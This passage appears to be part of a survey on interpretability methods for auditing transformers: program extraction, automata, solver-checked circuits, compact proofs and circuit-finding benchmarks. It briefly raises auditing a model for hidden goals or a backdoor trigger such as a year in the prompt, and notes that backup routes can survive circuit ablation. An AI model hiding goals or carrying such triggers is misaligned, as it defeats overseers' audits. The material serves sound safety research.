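The researchers also trained ten models from different random starting points for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks. Of these 80 models, 56 generalized and the method decompiled 56, but the two groups weren't identical. On one task, two models yielded programs although none of the ten generalized. On another, all ten generalized but only seven yielded programs. Successful extraction is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that a model will generalize to longer inputs.

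These repeated runs also show that whether one model's program describes another depends on the task. All ten models for the most-frequent-letter task yielded the same program, while nine models that copied lists backwards yielded four different ones. The mechanism can also change as a single model trains. On a harder copying task, Huang and colleagues extracted one program partway through training and another at the end. The later program was more complicated and relied more on an MLP layer, although accuracy had barely changed. An auditor who had explained the earlier version could not have told from the accuracy that the explanation was out of date.

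### What a failed extraction means for an audit

This method tends to fail on models that rely on shortcuts or messy rules of thumb, which are probably the models an auditor cares about most. Huang and colleagues reply that these failures reflect properties of the models rather than flaws in the method. No method can extract a short program from a model that hasn't learned one, and theory suggests that models that don't generalize are unlikely to have done so.

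The researchers tested whether the method fails only because it has to reproduce a model's erratic behaviour on long inputs. They took six models that were nearly perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but failed on much longer ones, and tried to match them on the short inputs alone. Three became decompilable. The other three did not, so their mechanisms seem to be complicated even where their answers are right. The three successes were of limited use, because a program that matches a model only on short inputs can't explain why the model fails on long ones.

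The reply is less convincing for the five formal languages on which models generalized but the method failed. All five models scored 100% on the longest strings. In each case the linear layer norm assumption didn't hold, and Huang and colleagues accept that the method can then miss a short program that the model implements. One of the five was the bracket language with a maximum depth of three. A short program for it exists, since the depth-four program needs only a 3 in place of the 4. The model may have learned something else, or the method may have missed the short program, and an auditor can't determine which from the failure alone.

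Another of the five languages is equivalent to Flipflop, which C-RASP can't express. Extraction failed for the model trained on this language, although the model had a perfect accuracy score. Huang and colleagues suggest that it did well because they tested it only on longer strings, not on especially hard ones. Other researchers have built harder test sets for Flipflop, and transformers make mistakes on them. The failed extraction may therefore have been a sign of a weakness that the accuracy test didn't detect, but nobody has reported running the harder test on this model.

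On most of these tasks, an auditor could find out whether a model generalizes by giving it longer inputs, which takes much less work than decompiling it. Extraction also explains why the model behaves as it does, but mainly for models that work well.

Huang and colleagues don't expect anyone to turn a whole language model into a short RASP program, because its training text is too varied. Weiss and colleagues had made a similar point about writing one by hand. However, a language model might contain short programs for particular jobs. The induction head from the list-copying model is a candidate, since researchers have also found induction heads in real language models. Huang and colleagues leave the search for other such programs to future work. The method would also need adapting, since it applies to models that encode positions the way GPT-2 does, and most newer language models encode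 them differently.

Their own case for the work's relevance to safety is more modest. They point out that on some tasks, such as copying random strings, transformers struggle to handle inputs unlike their training examples, so users can't always trust a model with those tasks. An auditor could use this theory to choose which tasks to test a large model on, without extracting anything from it.

### Finite-state machines

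A RASP program describes how information moves between positions, while a finite-state machine describes behaviour as a series of steps. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, and each new symbol either moves it to another state or leaves it in the same state. Parity needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far".

In *Extracting Finite State Machines from Transformers*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) recovered finite state machines from one-layer transformers trained on strings of 32 symbols. They adapted L*, a classic algorithm that learns a machine by asking two kinds of question. The first is what the model outputs for a particular string, which can be answered by running the model. The second is whether a proposed machine is correct, which would require checking infinitely many strings. Adriaensen and Maene instead compared the proposed machine with a rougher one,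 which they built by dividing the model's internal vectors into regions and treating each region as a state. When the two machines disagree, either the proposed machine is wrong about some string or the regions need to be smaller.

When a transformer had learned a language well, the states of the correct machine appeared as directions in its output layer. The same analysis helped explain failures. In some models the attention mechanism saturated, and the model then misidentified the symbols that determine the state. The transformers were very small, but a method that explains failures is closer to what an auditor needs than a decompiler that returns nothing when a model goes wrong.

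Adriaensen and Maene also found a problem with training only on valid strings, as Huang and colleagues did with their formal-language models. Several models that Adriaensen and Maene trained this way did well on much longer valid strings. On random strings, these models did worse than, or barely better than, a baseline that treats every symbol as a valid continuation. High scores on valid bracket strings, even very long ones, are therefore weak evidence of how a model handles invalid ones.

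*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes a related approach for large language models. Weighted automata attach numbers to their transitions, so they can represent the probabilities of different texts. They are attractive for verification because people can analyse them in parts and some methods provably recover them from samples. But any approach based on states has difficulty with some tasks that a transformer can do compactly, because a finite-state machine would need an enormous number of states to do them.

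### Checking for a known program

Adding one to a binary number is a task of this kind. A finite-state machine that does this for n-bit numbers needs a number of states that grows at least in proportion to 2ⁿ, and 2²⁴ is about 16.8 million. A two-layer transformer can do it with a short program in B-RASP, a dialect in which every value is true or false. In *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, Lu, Schmidt and Zhao (2026) tested whether training finds that program. Unlike Huang and colleagues, who extract a program without knowing it in advance, they start with a known program and look for it in the model.

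The program computes three things for each digit of the answer:

- the original digit in that place
- the carry, which is 1 if every digit to its right is 1
- the output, which is 1 if exactly one of the other two values is 1

For example, when one is added to 1011 (eleven), the carries into the digits are 0, 1, 1, 1 from left to right. An output digit is 1 only where the input digit differs from its carry. This is true of the first two digits, so the answer is 1100 (twelve).

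Lu and colleagues searched the model's internal activity for a direction representing each of the three values, the original digit, the carry and the output. They then ran the model on one input while copying in the activity along that direction from another input. If the direction holds the carry, for instance, the output should change exactly as the program predicts for a different carry. With 16-bit numbers, the predictions were right 98% of the time for the original digit, 96% for the carry and 97% for the output, compared with 50% by chance. Each value was also clearest in the part of the model where the program would place it: the first attention layer for the original digit, the first MLP for the carry and the second MLP for the output. The predictions were right at least 95% of the time for every length from eight to 24 bits.

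Because the search tunes each direction to make the predictions come true, it might have found agreement where there was none. The controls make this unlikely. When Lu and colleagues replaced the rule for the output with a wrong one, its score fell to 52% to 54%, and an untrained model scored about 50% on all three values. They also found that simple classifiers could read the values from the model with at least 97% accuracy, but copying activity along the classifiers' directions gave the predicted output only 68% to 82% of the time. Sharma and colleagues' bracket models had a similar gap between what researchers could read from the activity and what the models used.

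The program appeared late in training. With 16-bit numbers, the model had memorised its training examples by about step 1,800 but didn't solve new ones reliably until about step 18,600. The scores for the three values rose from chance to above 95% between steps 12,500 and 18,600. Training accuracy was perfect throughout that period, so it didn't show that the mechanism was changing.

This is strong evidence that ordinary training can find the algorithm that theory predicts, at least for this task and the similar task of subtracting one. The result also depended on the training settings, because the lowest of the three scores fell to 53% when Lu and colleagues removed weight decay, which pushes parameters towards zero during training. Their method is useful to an auditor who already suspects a particular mechanism and can write it down precisely, but an auditor who doesn't know what might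 be wrong with a model would first have to come up with a hypothesis.

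## Checking extracted circuits by exhaustive tests and automated proof

Huang and colleagues' 90% threshold allows exceptions, which may be what an auditor cares about most. On a small enough task, researchers can remove doubt about exceptions within a declared domain, which is an explicitly listed or bounded set of inputs. They either run every input in it or have a computer prove a claim about all of them.

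### How a solver checks a claim

An SMT solver (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories) takes a set of logical and arithmetic constraints and searches for values that satisfy all of them. To check a circuit, researchers write down its computation, the limits of the declared domain and the negation of the claim they hope to prove. Suppose the claim is that a circuit accepts a string of up to four round brackets only if they nest correctly. The solver then searches for a string of up to four brackets that the circuit accepts even though it doesn't nest. The search can end in three ways:

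- The solver finds such a string, which is a counterexample. For a circuit that follows the Equal-Count rule, it might return "))((".
- The solver shows that the constraints contradict each other. No counterexample exists, so the claim holds for every input in the domain.
- The solver runs out of time or can't decide, and the question stays open.

The solver works on a translation of the circuit, and the translation may contain mistakes. Lee and colleagues, who used the solver Z3, ran each counterexample through the actual program and counted it only if the program gave a wrong answer. A proof has no equally simple test. If the translation is wrong, the proof may not apply to the actual circuit.

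The claim may also be weaker than the task. In frequency ranking, a program has to list the distinct symbols in its input from most to least common, with tied symbols in order of first appearance. Lee and colleagues left the rule for ties out of the formula they gave the solver. Any counterexample was still a real failure, but a proof would not have shown that the program handled ties correctly.

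### Programs that are readable by design

Lee and colleagues were studying Transformer Programs, a type of transformer that Dan Friedman, Alexander Wettig and Danqi Chen designed in 2023 so that researchers could read code directly off the trained model. The model needs no decompilation to RASP because each component can perform only a simple operation. An attention head either copies a value from one position or adds up the values from every position that matches a rule. An MLP is a lookup table. A final classifier adds up a score for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

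Early in training, a component can blend several options, such as different variables that a head might read. Training gradually narrows it to one, which can reduce accuracy. One addition model got 90.5% of its answers entirely right while it could still blend, but the code extracted from it at that point got only 14.2% right, so the code would not have described the model accurately.

One Transformer Program, a counter, scored 100% on its sampled test but answered six when given seven copies of the symbol 4. Its code counts correctly. At each position that holds a 4, the program marks every position with a 4 and adds one for each, which gives seven. The error comes from the classifier, which has no label for seven because it takes its labels from the training examples.

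Lee and colleagues ran a second model with the same architecture on all 335,922 lists in the domain, and it got 42 wrong. The missing label explains only six of these errors, which were on the lists of seven identical symbols. In the other 36 lists, one symbol appeared six times, and six was an available label. A random sample of 2,000 lists from the domain would miss all 42 errors about 78% of the time.

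Lee and colleagues then retrained the model five times from different random starting points, with many more examples of high counts. All five models were correct on all 335,922 lists.

The same approach worked much less well for sorting, where the domain has 19,530 inputs. The baseline program scored perfectly on its sampled test, but it sorted six copies of 3 into a 1 followed by five 3s. Five models trained in the ordinary way averaged 11 errors. Adding examples with many repeated symbols fixed the lists of six identical symbols in all five, but raised the average to about 48 errors. About 30 retraining runs with different mixtures of training examples produced one model with no errors, but Lee and colleagues don't consider this a reliable repair.

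Scores can also mislead because of what they count. Token accuracy is the percentage of individual output symbols that are right, while sequence accuracy counts an answer only if all of it is right. The two can be far apart, as these baseline results show:

| Task | Token accuracy | Sequence accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Brackets, one type | 99.89% | 98.60% |
| Brackets, two types | 99.35% | 95.75% |
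| Frequency ranking | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% |

For the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct frequency ranking is 4, 3, 1, but the program output 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the error through the code. For second place, all the contributions but one added up to 15.894 for 3 and 15.797 for 4. The remaining contribution, from a correct count of the 4s, lowered the score for 3 by 8.584 and the score for 4 by only 1.445, so 4 won. A later program, trained with more ties, output 4, 1, 1, again because a correct count pushed the scores the wrong way.

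Each of these two programs has more than 2,000 lines of code and 96 learned components. Lee and colleagues could explain particular errors but did not recover the whole ranking algorithm, which suggests that a program may be too complicated to understand as a whole even when a person can read each line.

The solver also became slow on slightly longer inputs. In one task, the model has to report, for each item in a list, how many distinct symbols occur as often as that item does. The solver took about 100 minutes to check lists of six items. It hadn't finished checking lists of seven after eight hours, so Lee and colleagues instead ran the program on all 279,936 of them and found no errors.

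### Four properties of a circuit

A solver has more to offer when a claim covers infinitely many cases. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, checked circuits for four properties:

- Equivalence: the circuit makes the same decision as a short reference program on every input in the domain.
- Invariance: changes to the input that are irrelevant to the task don't change the decision.
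- Edge necessity: for each connection in the circuit, there is at least one input on which removing that connection changes the decision.
- Robustness: the decision stays the same if every number in the circuit's final vector shifts by up to a fixed amount.

In one task the circuit only has to choose between a single and a double closing quote, and in the other between a square and a curly closing bracket. The circuit's scores for all other tokens don't matter.

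Somani began with a small model of about 8,000 parameters, with only 128 possible inputs for each task. A quote circuit with three connections and a bracket circuit with six passed all four checks. A computer could complete the first three checks by trying every input, but not the fourth, robustness, because a vector can be shifted slightly in infinitely many ways.

For a model with no normalization before its output, a simple formula gives the largest safe shift, or robustness radius:

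radius = winning margin ÷ total difference between the two answers' weights

Suppose the final vector is (0.5, 0.25). The score for a single quote is twice the first number minus the second, or 0.75. The score for a double quote is the second number minus the first, or −0.25. The single quote wins by a margin of 1. The two answers' weights on the first number are 2 and −1, a difference of 3, and their weights on the second are −1 and 1, a difference of 2. These differences add up to 5, so the radius is the margin divided by 5, or 0.2.

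The most damaging shift of that size lowers the first number to 0.3 and raises the second to 0.45. Both scores are then 0.15. After any smaller shift, the single quote still scores higher. If there are more than two possible answers, the radius is the smallest value the formula gives for any competitor.

Normalization interferes with this calculation. Somani's first small models replaced layer normalization with a substitute that switches between several linear formulas. In a retrained model of the same design, a tiny shift could change which formula applied to half the inputs in each task, and the checker returned "unknown" for robustness, although Somani found no shift that changed a decision. A model without normalization passed the same check.

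### Searching for an exact circuit at GPT-2's size

Somani then moved to a model the size of GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads. This model used variant attention and MLP functions that are easier to write as constraints. Somani also removed all 25 of the model's normalization steps through further training, which raised its prediction loss by only 0.0087.

Somani first aimed to find a small circuit in this model that made the right decision on every prompt. In each of three attempts, Somani selected circuits using one set of prompts and tested them once on prompts not used in the selection. Somani then added those test prompts to the selection set for the next attempt.

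| Attempt | Selection prompts | New test prompts | Quote circuit correct | Bracket circuit correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| B | 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| C | 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

The bracket circuit in attempt A was perfect on the prompts used to select it. The bracket circuit in attempt C was perfect on new prompts too, but it had 340 connections and included all 144 heads, so it hardly simplified the model. The quote circuit in attempt C had only 17 connections but got one prompt wrong.

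All of these circuits would pass a 90% threshold for faithfulness, but a single wrong answer in the domain rules out a proof of equivalence. Both tasks require the same operation, finding the opening mark and copying its type. Somani therefore attributes the difference to how the model distributes the two behaviours over its components, not to the difficulty of the tasks. For an auditor, this means a simple behaviour need not have a small exact circuit.

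### Building a circuit that a solver can check

The search had not produced a small exact circuit, so Somani built one for the quote task. The declared domain was the 1,280 prompts from attempt C, half for each quote type, with none held back for testing. The selected circuit used two attention heads. Somani replaced the learned rule for where each head attends with a short program that depends only on the tokens and their positions.

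Retraining the whole model around these programs eventually restored perfect behaviour, but Somani could then remove both programs without changing any of the model's decisions. Before the replacement, the model still made 1,256 of the 1,280 decisions correctly with the two heads ablated, so it already had a backup route that didn't depend on them. Retraining had extended this route to the other 24 prompts.

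Somani started again, this time freezing every parameter except those through which the programs write their results into the model. Without the programs, these parameters contribute nothing, so training them can't create a new way around the programs. The model then got all 1,280 prompts right, and the circuit needed only one of the two programs. The final circuit has three connections: from the token vectors to the first MLP layer, from that layer to the remaining program, and from the program to the output. Other researchers have found a similar quote circuit in a model trained so that most of its weights are zero.

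This circuit passed all four checks. Somani required it to withstand shifts of 0.01, and the smallest radius for any prompt was 0.01515. The whole check took 67 seconds. With an earlier encoding, setting up a single prompt took about 494 seconds, so setting up all 1,280 would have taken about a week. The new check is fast because the program fixes where the head attends, which leaves only exact arithmetic with fractions, so no search is needed.

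Somani stresses that the proof applies only to the rebuilt model. It doesn't show that the original model closes quotes in this way, or that it contains any circuit with three connections. An auditor usually has to report on the model people are using, and can't replace its parts with ones that are easier to check. A developer could deploy a rebuilt model instead, but Somani's rebuilding covered only a single choice between two tokens and made the model slightly worse at predicting text. Perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, rose from 24.67 to 25.57.

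The backup route is a problem even in the rebuilt model. Every connection is necessary to the circuit, but in the full model, removing both programs still leaves 1,256 decisions correct. If this behaviour had been harmful, an auditor who relied on the proof of necessity and disabled those heads would have left 98% of it in place. Removing the whole circuit that Somani first selected leaves 710 correct, not far above the 640 expected from guessing.

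Somani also used a solver to test proposed explanations of circuits without rebuilding the circuits. A small network learned to imitate each circuit, and the solver compared the explanation with this network. One explanation of a quote circuit agreed with all the data used to select it, but the solver found that the explanation and the circuit gave different answers for the three-symbol input `!"!`.

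### Shorter proofs from better explanations

Testing a model on every input proves its accuracy, but the proof is long. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes that anyone who understands how a model works should be able to write a shorter proof. The length of that proof and the accuracy it guarantees then measure how good the explanation of the model is.

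"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 one-layer transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. Each model has one attention head, which copies the numbers it attends to and gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. For the input 10, 20, 30, 31, about 77% of the attention goes to 31 and nearly all the rest to 30, so the model answers 31.

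Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. Three of them show the trade-off:

| What the proof uses | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (tries every input) | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| The separate paths through the model | 34 million | 95.31% |
| The full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the model is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on more varied inputs made from the same numbers, so the proof needs to check only the simpler ones. The shortest proofs go further and assume that any part of the model the explanation doesn't cover does as much harm as it could. This assumption keeps the guarantee valid but can lower it to 70% when the true accuracy is above 99.9%. Among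 proofs of the same length, the guarantee was higher for models that fitted the explanation more closely.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used compact proofs to settle a disagreement between two earlier teams, who had published different explanations of the same kind of small network. The network combines two rearrangements of five objects into one, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs. Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed and based a proof on it. Across 100 trained networks, the proof took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds to try every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them. A proof based on one of the earlier explanations did not guarantee any accuracy for any of the networks.

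The new proof also guaranteed nothing for about half the networks. Wu and colleagues examined these and found that many really did differ from their explanation, so the failed proofs had exposed a gap in it. They warn, however, that a failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation, because the proof may rest on needlessly pessimistic assumptions. Experiments that intervene on a network's internals, by contrast, can appear to support a false explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated one earlier team's interventions on a network for which that team's explanation could not be true, and the results still pointed in the direction the team had taken as support.

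Compact proofs have not been scaled to large models, mainly because errors compound. An explanation always differs a little from the real network, and a proof has to allow for the worst way these differences could combine. Suppose each layer adds an error of 0.01 and can at most double any error it receives. The worst-case error is 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two and 0.07 after three, but about 41 after 12 layers, the depth of GPT-2 Small. The real errors may largely cancel out, but a proof can't rely on this unless someone can show why they do. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why. They suggest settling for estimates of the typical case, which is close to what ARC is trying to produce.

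The other obstacle is that people have had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) proposes a general recipe that could, in principle, turn any model's crosscoder into a proof of the model's accuracy. A crosscoder describes the activity in all of a model's layers with one shared dictionary of features. In the main experiments, on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the recipe gave meaningful bounds for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. It is not yet practical for large models.

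### Guarantees for small changes to an input

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched for circuits in small image classifiers using existing tools that prove a classifier's answer won't change when its input changes slightly. Their method runs the network and a candidate circuit side by side and removes a component only if it can prove that the two outputs stay close for every image in a neighbourhood of the original. All the resulting circuits had this guarantee. Circuits selected by testing sample images were about the same size, but only 9.5% to 46.5% of them, depending on the dataset, stayed close to the network throughout the neighbourhood. Finding a circuit took between three and 50 minutes on average with the proof-based method, compared with less than a second when testing samples.

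Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied a related method to GPT-2 Small. Earlier work had given two of its first-layer heads the same label because both attend to an earlier copy of a repeated name. Zhang's team tested the heads on 60 prompts, allowing every number in the input vectors to shift by up to 0.0005. They proved that the first head's main target stayed the same on all 60 prompts, but could prove this for the second head on only one prompt.

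This difference between the heads is real but has little bearing on how they handle other prompts. Even a shift of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the neighbourhood contains no other text that a user could type. The proof failed for both heads at 0.002.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, considered neighbourhoods large enough to include synonyms. They studied replacement models, which are trained to imitate parts of a model in a more readable form. For GPT-2, they calculated bounds on how far each replacement could depart from the original part, and found that the gap grew in later layers. They also found inputs that produced large gaps, so loose bounds don't fully explain the result.

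When Ladner and Althoff retrained one substitute to keep the gap small, its bound fell by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of its 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 when the wording changed. GPT-2 may be partly responsible, because replacing one word with a synonym changed its predicted next token 21% of the time. They had to check each layer separately because current verifiers can't handle the whole model.

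### Inputs outside the domain

For decisions on a finite list of inputs, a proof and an exhaustive test give the same answer. Running Somani's circuit on all 1,280 prompts would have shown that it was always right. Proof adds something when there are infinitely many cases, as with shifts to a vector, or when an explanation lets it cover many inputs at once.

Neither method covers inputs outside the domain. Somani recorded a counterexample that the solver had found outside the 1,280 prompts. Lee and colleagues' retrained counters are correct on every list of up to seven items, but they would presumably fail on eight copies of 4. Their training lists had at most seven items, so their classifiers have no label for eight.

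A solver can't simply remove the limit on input length. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) explains that most work on verifying neural networks assumes a fixed number of inputs, so an algorithm can always determine whether a property holds, although it may take a very long time. No algorithm can do this in every case for transformers, which accept inputs of any length.

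The theory of length generalization doesn't fill this gap, even for brackets. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that the restricted C-RASP programs, the ones with a calculable test length, can't recognise brackets nested up to a maximum depth, because they can't compare a count with a fixed number, as in "at most four brackets open". A mathematician may still be able to prove a particular program correct at every length, but no general procedure exists for doing so.

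A frontier model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs. A proof could in principle cover them all, but someone would first have to write the claim as a formula. That is easy for "the closing quote matches the opening one", but nobody knows how to do it for "the model has no hidden goal". An auditor who suspects a specific trigger, such as a year in the prompt, can state a claim about which years set off the behaviour precisely enough for a solver to check.

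## Whether extraction methods find the right mechanism

A solver can prove that a circuit gives the right answer for every input in a domain, but the model may still be using a different circuit. Researchers test extraction methods for this mistake by running them on models whose mechanism they already know. Other studies have found that several different circuits in one network can pass the usual checks, so passing them doesn't establish which circuit the model uses.

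### Compiling a program into a transformer

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe how their compiler turns a RASP program into a transformer with a known mechanism. One of their examples computes, at each position, the share of tokens so far that are the letter x. For "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiler works in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph with one node per operation. Here one operation marks each x with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and the next averages the marks.
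2. List the values that each operation could produce.
3. Turn each operation into a component from a hand-built library. Marking becomes an MLP layer and averaging becomes an attention head.
4. Assign the components to layers, so that each runs after the ones it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own dimensions in the running vector, which no other variable may use.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

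The resulting model has a running vector of 14 numbers. Twelve encode the input, one holds the marks and one holds the running share, so anyone who knows the labels can read off the whole computation.

Compiled models are much tidier than trained transformers. Their weight matrices and internal vectors consist mainly of zeros, no two variables share a dimension, and the compiler leaves out layer normalization. An extraction method could do well on a compiled model simply because the model contains almost nothing except the circuit.

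Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by compressing the running vector into fewer dimensions, which forces variables to share them. The letter-counting model worked about as well with six dimensions as with 14. A compressed sorting model also stayed nearly perfect at its task, but its layers' outputs no longer matched the original's. Their cosine similarity averaged about 0.8, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The original model recorded each number's target position by switching on one of several dimensions, while the compressed model seemed to record it as a single quantity. The program therefore no longer described exactly how the model worked, even though the model's answers had hardly changed. Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled models as a minimum bar, not as full validation of a method.

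### Training a model to follow a circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) keeps the known circuit but lets training set the weights. It contains 86 small transformers, 85 of which follow programs compiled with Tracr. The other follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers found by hand in GPT-2 Small for indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

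Gupta and colleagues assign each step of a program to a component of a new transformer, which also has spare components. They then train the transformer to meet three requirements:

- It gives the right answers on ordinary inputs.
- It responds to swaps as the program would. When researchers copy in a component's activity from a run on another input, much as Lu and colleagues did, the output should change just as the program predicts.
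- It ignores swaps in the spare components.

The last requirement is new. A model can meet the first two while components outside the intended circuit still affect its output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the model has three components, a, b and c, that each hold x. The model outputs 3a + 2 + b − c, and the intended circuit is a alone. When x is 1, the output is 5. Copying in a from a run where x is 4 gives 14, which matches the program. But copying in b from that run instead gives 8, because b and c no longer cancel out. When Gupta and colleagues trained models without the third requirement, components outside the intended circuits did affect the output.

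The weights of the finished models are distributed much like those of an ordinary trained transformer. But whether the known circuits appear correct depends somewhat on how researchers test them. Replacing the output of a component outside the circuit with its average had no effect, but replacing it with zero sometimes did. Gupta and colleagues accept that their circuits may not be entirely correct, though they add that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

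The comparison of circuit-finding methods used 16 of the models. ACDC tests connections by intervening on them and keeps those that matter to the output. Subnetwork probing trains a mask that switches parts of the model off. Edge attribution patching (EAP) saves time by estimating each connection's effect from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. EAP with integrated gradients, a more careful version, combines estimates from several points between two inputs.

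ACDC clearly beat the usual form of subnetwork probing, though earlier tests had not shown a clear difference between the two. EAP with integrated gradients did about as well as ACDC, and plain EAP did badly. However, the benchmark models had very small gradients, possibly because the researchers had trained them until they passed every swap test. If that is why plain EAP did badly, the result reflects how the researchers made the models more than how EAP would do on a language model.

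Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their models are very small and that each performs only one task. They still argue that a method that can't find the circuit in these models won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models.

### The same methods on language models

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) directly test whether validation on small models carries over to larger ones. They ran many of the same methods on a small model with a known circuit for indirect object identification and on four language models, the largest being Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The language models' tasks were indirect object identification, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

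Because the circuit is known, a method can be scored by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen connection from the circuit above a randomly chosen one from outside it. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.5. The correct circuits in the language models are unknown, so Mueller and colleagues measured faithfulness instead. They extracted circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and measured how far each circuit's preference between two answers differed from the full model's. A score of 0 means the preferences matched at every size.

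The table compares the methods that ran on all 11 combinations of language model and task. The last column is the average of the 11 published scores.

| Method | Known circuit (1 is best) | Language models (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP, integrated gradients on activations | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| EAP, replacing signals with their average | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| EAP, replacing signals with those from a contrasting input | 0.73 | 0.08 |
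| EAP, integrated gradients on inputs | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Node attribution patching, integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.30 | 0.39 |

The methods' ranking on the known circuit only partly matched their ranking on language models. Versions of EAP, which score individual connections, beat node attribution patching, which scores whole components, on both. But on the known circuit, the version of EAP that was best overall on language models only tied with information flow routes, a method that looks for similar vectors without intervening on the model. On language models, information flow routes did little better than random scores.

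Edge activation patching gave the most surprising result. It measures the effect of each connection exactly instead of estimating it, but it is too slow for the larger models, so it isn't in the table. It scored 0.28 on the known circuit, well below random, yet its score of 0.02 on GPT-2 Small was the best of any method. Following Gupta and colleagues' advice to discard methods that fail on a known circuit would have ruled out the most faithful method for GPT-2 Small. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for this method because it needs so much compute, which may have hurt its performance. It also tests connections one at a time, so it can miss the combined effect of removing several at once.

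A weakness of this comparison is that its two columns measure different things. A method may reproduce a language model's behaviour through connections that the model doesn't normally rely on, and detecting that requires a known circuit to check against. The comparison also includes only one model with a known circuit. The results give an auditor little reason to choose between two reasonable methods based on toy validation, though they don't show that such validation is useless.

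Mueller and colleagues also compared methods for locating a single variable inside a model, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. They tested each method with swaps. The best method tuned its directions to pass this test, as Lu and colleagues did for binary addition. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the model's vectors.

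More recent work uses known circuits to train an extraction method as well as to test it. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* trained a neural network on 25 cases with known circuits and used it to predict the circuits in 16 others. Its median score was 0.946, on the same scale as the known-circuit column above. The median fell to 0.926 when the network could not combine information about related connections. A different method, fitted to each model separately, reached 0.950.

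These scores are high, but all the models came from the same training procedure, so the network may have partly learned what such models look like. Models with known circuits are also hard to produce, and only eight of the 30 new candidates the researchers trained passed their checks. Nobody can train the network on frontier models in the same way, because nobody knows their true circuits.

### Several circuits in one small network

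Grading against an answer key assumes there is one right answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for a computer to list the possible circuits. Their main example was exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

A network with four hidden units illustrates the problem. The units compute "x or y", "x and y", "x but not y" and "y but not x". The network subtracts the second unit's output from the first's, adds the outputs of the other two, and answers 1 if the total is above 0.5.

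| x, y | Or | And | Only x | Only y | Full total | Or − And | Only x + Only y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One researcher keeps only Or and And and sets the other units to zero. The network still answers correctly on every input, and removing either remaining unit breaks the circuit. The researcher reports that the network checks for "at least one, but not both". Another researcher keeps Only x and Only y, gets the same results, and reports that the network checks for x alone or y alone. Both circuits are faithful and minimal, but they share no units.

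Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They found 85 circuits in it that reproduced its answers perfectly. When they labeled each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, they found an average of about 536 consistent sets of labels per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in all. A circuit can have many sets of labels because the labels depend on which activations count as true. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs outputs 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if 1 and 2 both count as true, but AND if only 2 does.

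They also worked in reverse, starting with an algorithm and looking for places in the network where it might run. For two candidate algorithms, they found 159 placements that passed every swap test, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation when they started from circuits. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

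XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, and a circuit can match four answers by luck. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell, but it stopped falling significantly after four gates. A frontier model does far more than four things, so fewer alternative explanations may fit it by accident. The researchers concede that the problem might shrink in large models but think anyone who believes this needs to show why.

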